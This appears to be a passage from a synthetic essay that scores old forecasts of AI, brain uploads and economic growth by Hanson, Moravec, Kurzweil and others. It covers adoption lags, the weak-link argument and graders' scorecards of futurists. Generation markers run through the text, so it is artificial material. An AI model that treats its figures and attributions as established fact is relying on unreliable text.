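Money doesn't explain why AI first moved ahead of brain emulation. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton took about a week to train the network that began the present AI boom, using two graphics cards made for computer games. The next year the European Union started the Human Brain Project, which spent about €600 million over ten years. It supported a lot of neuroscience and computing, but it didn't emulate a brain.

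Investors mostly funded AI after it had shown results, and AI could show results early. Even a poor translation program is useful to somebody, so its maker can sell it and spend the money on a better one. Brain uploading had no such early product, because a map of half a brain can't do part of a lawyer's work. Hanson's theory of investment implied this problem, since it assumed that people fund profitable projects. But he applied the theory only to the years after the first upload, not to the decades before it, when somebody had to pay for scanners with nothing to sell.

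### Too few precedents for a date

Hanson's dates for faster growth need a different explanation, because they don't depend on any view about AI. The three past eras in his 2008 article lasted 16, nine and seven doublings, an average of 10.7. If such lengths vary in the usual bell-shaped way, three examples give an 80% range for the next one of

10.7 ± 10.3 doublings,

which runs from less than one to 21. The industrial economy has now doubled about 11 times. At today's pace of one doubling every 23 years, the top of the range falls in the middle of the twenty-third century. The data were compatible with a change in 1850 and with a change in 2250, so a median of 2025 was never worth much.

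Hanson warned of large uncertainties, and a weak method can still be the best one available. He argued in 2008 that it would be foolish to expect all the patterns to continue, but also foolish to ignore them. Three precedents are enough reason to take very fast growth seriously, but we can't use them to predict which century it will happen in.

The forecast was about the whole economy, so the growth in AI companies' revenue, which was several-fold a year by 2025, does not show that 2025 was a good guess. The curve behind the forecast also contained no information about AI, so if a new growth mode does begin in the 2030s, Hanson's 1998 median will have been close by accident.

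### Ability, price and adoption

Kurzweil and Rifkin, and Moravec in his dates for robots, tended to go straight from predicting what a machine could do to predicting what everyone would do with it. The roboticist Brooks blames many bad forecasts on this in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He separates the time it takes to develop an idea from the stages that come after, and estimates that it takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A forecaster who skips stages can be right about the invention but decades too early about its effects.

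*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Hanson would call that inconsistent, because employers will use computers that can do everything more cheaply than people. But laws, habits and customers who prefer people could delay full automation even after machines can do every task better, and this may explain some of the 69-year gap.

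*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and found a similar split. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with a usual medium-term forecast of 2.0%.

Hanson mostly avoided this mistake. In his 1998 model, machines replace people only when they cost less, and the paper on investment, written in March of that year, explains why a technology can spread widely without changing the growth rate. He also wrote that many people assumed the economy would soon double every two years because computing power did, forgetting the slower physical processes that computers depend on. Over the next 28 years, computing kept improving while world growth slowed.

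Economists still use a version of the argument. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If a job has ten steps that take an hour each and AI makes five of them instant, the job still takes five hours. If AI makes nine instant, the job takes one hour, and automating the last step is then worth more than automating the other nine was. Jones therefore expects AI to affect growth slowly at first, over decades. If it eventually removes nearly all the weak links, he thinks US growth per person could rise from its usual 2% a year to more than 5%. Jones has been an employee of Anthropic since June 2026, but he finished the paper before the company approached him.

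The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises a serious objection to the idea that AI's effects have been slow because adoption is slow. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argues that AI workers should be easier to take on than people. Hiring a person is risky because an employer can't tell who is good, but a company could start another copy of a model it has already tested. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so if AI could do their jobs, companies would be spending trillions on it. He concludes that the models weren't good enough yet.

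Revenue has grown a lot since Patel wrote that, but Epoch's results support him. In November 2026 the models still failed at whole jobs, before habits or regulations could matter. This also fits the weak-link argument, since an employer whose AI does nine steps out of ten still needs someone to do the tenth. Patel's point counts most against the view that today's AI could already transform the economy if managers used it.

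### Forecasts that didn't need uploads

Hanson's most specific forecast, that uploads come first, will almost certainly fail. His reasoning about wages and growth is still used because his 1998 paper covers any machine that can do a person's work. In the 2012 talk, he said that cheap copying, fast growth and falling wages followed from robots in general, and that only his later conclusions, such as teams of copied friends and bosses who think faster than their staff, required uploads.

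Making the forecasts conditional was good practice, and it limited the damage when the premise about AI went wrong. But a forecast that nobody has been able to test hasn't succeeded yet. Until its condition is met, a conditional forecast can't be proved wrong, however implausible the condition. Hanson deserves more credit than someone who chose an implausible condition, because part of his is coming true and other economists still get a surge in growth when they rebuild the argument with different assumptions.

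One part of Hanson's argument, that the change could be sudden, did depend on uploads. In the 2008 article, he pictured human tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. The change is sudden only if the land has a wide, flat plateau, so that a small rise floods a great many jobs at once. He expected a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were uploads, which would be about as good as people at nearly everything. AI is far better than people at some things and worse at others, so it takes over different jobs at different times. This gives workers more warning and makes the slower version of his transition more likely.

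### How much was luck?

Moravec has said that luck helped him, and there are signs of it. His estimate of the brain's power came from a range that, even by his own figures, spanned a factor of a hundred. He also expected quantum parts to keep computers improving. Computers did keep improving, so his date was good, but the improvement came from graphics chips, paid for by people who wanted better-looking games.

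Selection also matters, because people remember the forecasts that came close. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. With that many predictions, a few would land close to any given date. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts chose much the same dates as amateurs.

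Moravec's record would be hard to achieve by chance, because his forecasts came true for both supercomputers and personal computers. He published his calculations, so readers could see that these forecasts depended mostly on the trend in computing prices. His date for human-level AI is a separate question. If it proves accurate, his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power will deserve only a little of the credit.

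### How other forecasters have done

Several people have tried to score futurists systematically. They collect old predictions, split them into separate claims, and decide which came true.

| Scorer | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albright, 2002 | Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* | 80% right on computers and communication, 50% on other technology |
| Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013 | About 1,000 published technology forecasts | More accurate than random guesses, even 10 to 25 years ahead |
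| Armstrong, 2013 and 2020 | Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019 | Volunteers judged a little over 40% at least weakly true for 2009, and about 24% for 2019 |
| Holden Karnofsky, 2022 | Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein | Asimov did well, Heinlein badly, Clarke in between |
| Dan Luu, 2022 | About ten well-known futurists | Most were right 10% of the time or less |

Hanson cited the first two in *The Age of Em* as evidence that people can forecast the future. Slate Star Codex said he was overstating it, because most of those forecasts were simple numbers for 10 to 30 years ahead, while his book describes a whole society. Hanson's only example with a similar scope was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins. Slate Star Codex judged eight of its 28 predictions at least somewhat correct. The predictions included cameras that send pictures around the world and strawberries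 as large as apples.

A forecaster's score can depend as much on who grades the predictions as on who made them. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and found 86% of them correct. Luu graded a different selection of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% correct. Karnofsky paid a research group, Arb Research, to collect and grade the science fiction writers' predictions, and concluded that futurists' records looked fine. Luu thought such gradings were too generous, and found that the better forecasters usually knew the particular subject deeply and learned from their earlier mistakes.

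The previous sections cover 15 forecasts by 1990s authors that either came true early or had dates that have now passed. Moravec made six of them. He was right in three about hardware and one about computers that write their own programs, but wrong about two generations of robots. The other nine, by Hanson, Vinge, Rifkin, Merkle and Kurzweil, all failed. The overall score is 4 out of 15, or 27%, which is close to Kurzweil's score for 2019 and much better than the scores of most of the futurists Luu looked at. The sample is small, though, and counting Moravec's three hardware forecasts as one would lower the score to 2 out of 13.

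The pattern matches the one Albright found. Computing is easier to forecast than other technology because its price has followed a fairly steady trend for decades. The 1990s forecasts did badly when they went beyond that trend to robots, brain scans, jobs or world output.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy doubted in 2019 that studies like these can settle how good long-range forecasting is. He found that old forecasts were rarely precise enough to judge and hardly any came with probabilities. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that so few AI forecasts have reached their dates that nobody knows whose probabilities to trust. Hanson's forecast, with a median of 2025, is unusual in having both a probability and a deadline.

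Unlike Kurzweil, who expected too much, recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world politics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have done well. Todd himself had expected AI to reach 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

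Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It. AI won gold in July 2025, so their Brier score on that question was 0.95, far worse than Hanson's 0.25 for his growth median. Ajeya Cotra, a professional AI forecaster, published predictions for 2026 in January. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her predictions about programming were much too conservative.

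Todd's result covers a short period when AI was improving unusually fast. Armstrong and Sotala's covers six decades, in which every forecaster whose date had passed had expected AI too soon. Hanson learned his caution in that longer period. On AI he ended up in the same position as the superforecasters, but he expected faster growth too soon. Moravec and Vinge were more optimistic about machine intelligence than nearly everyone in the 1990s, and they are the ones whose dates for it could still prove right.
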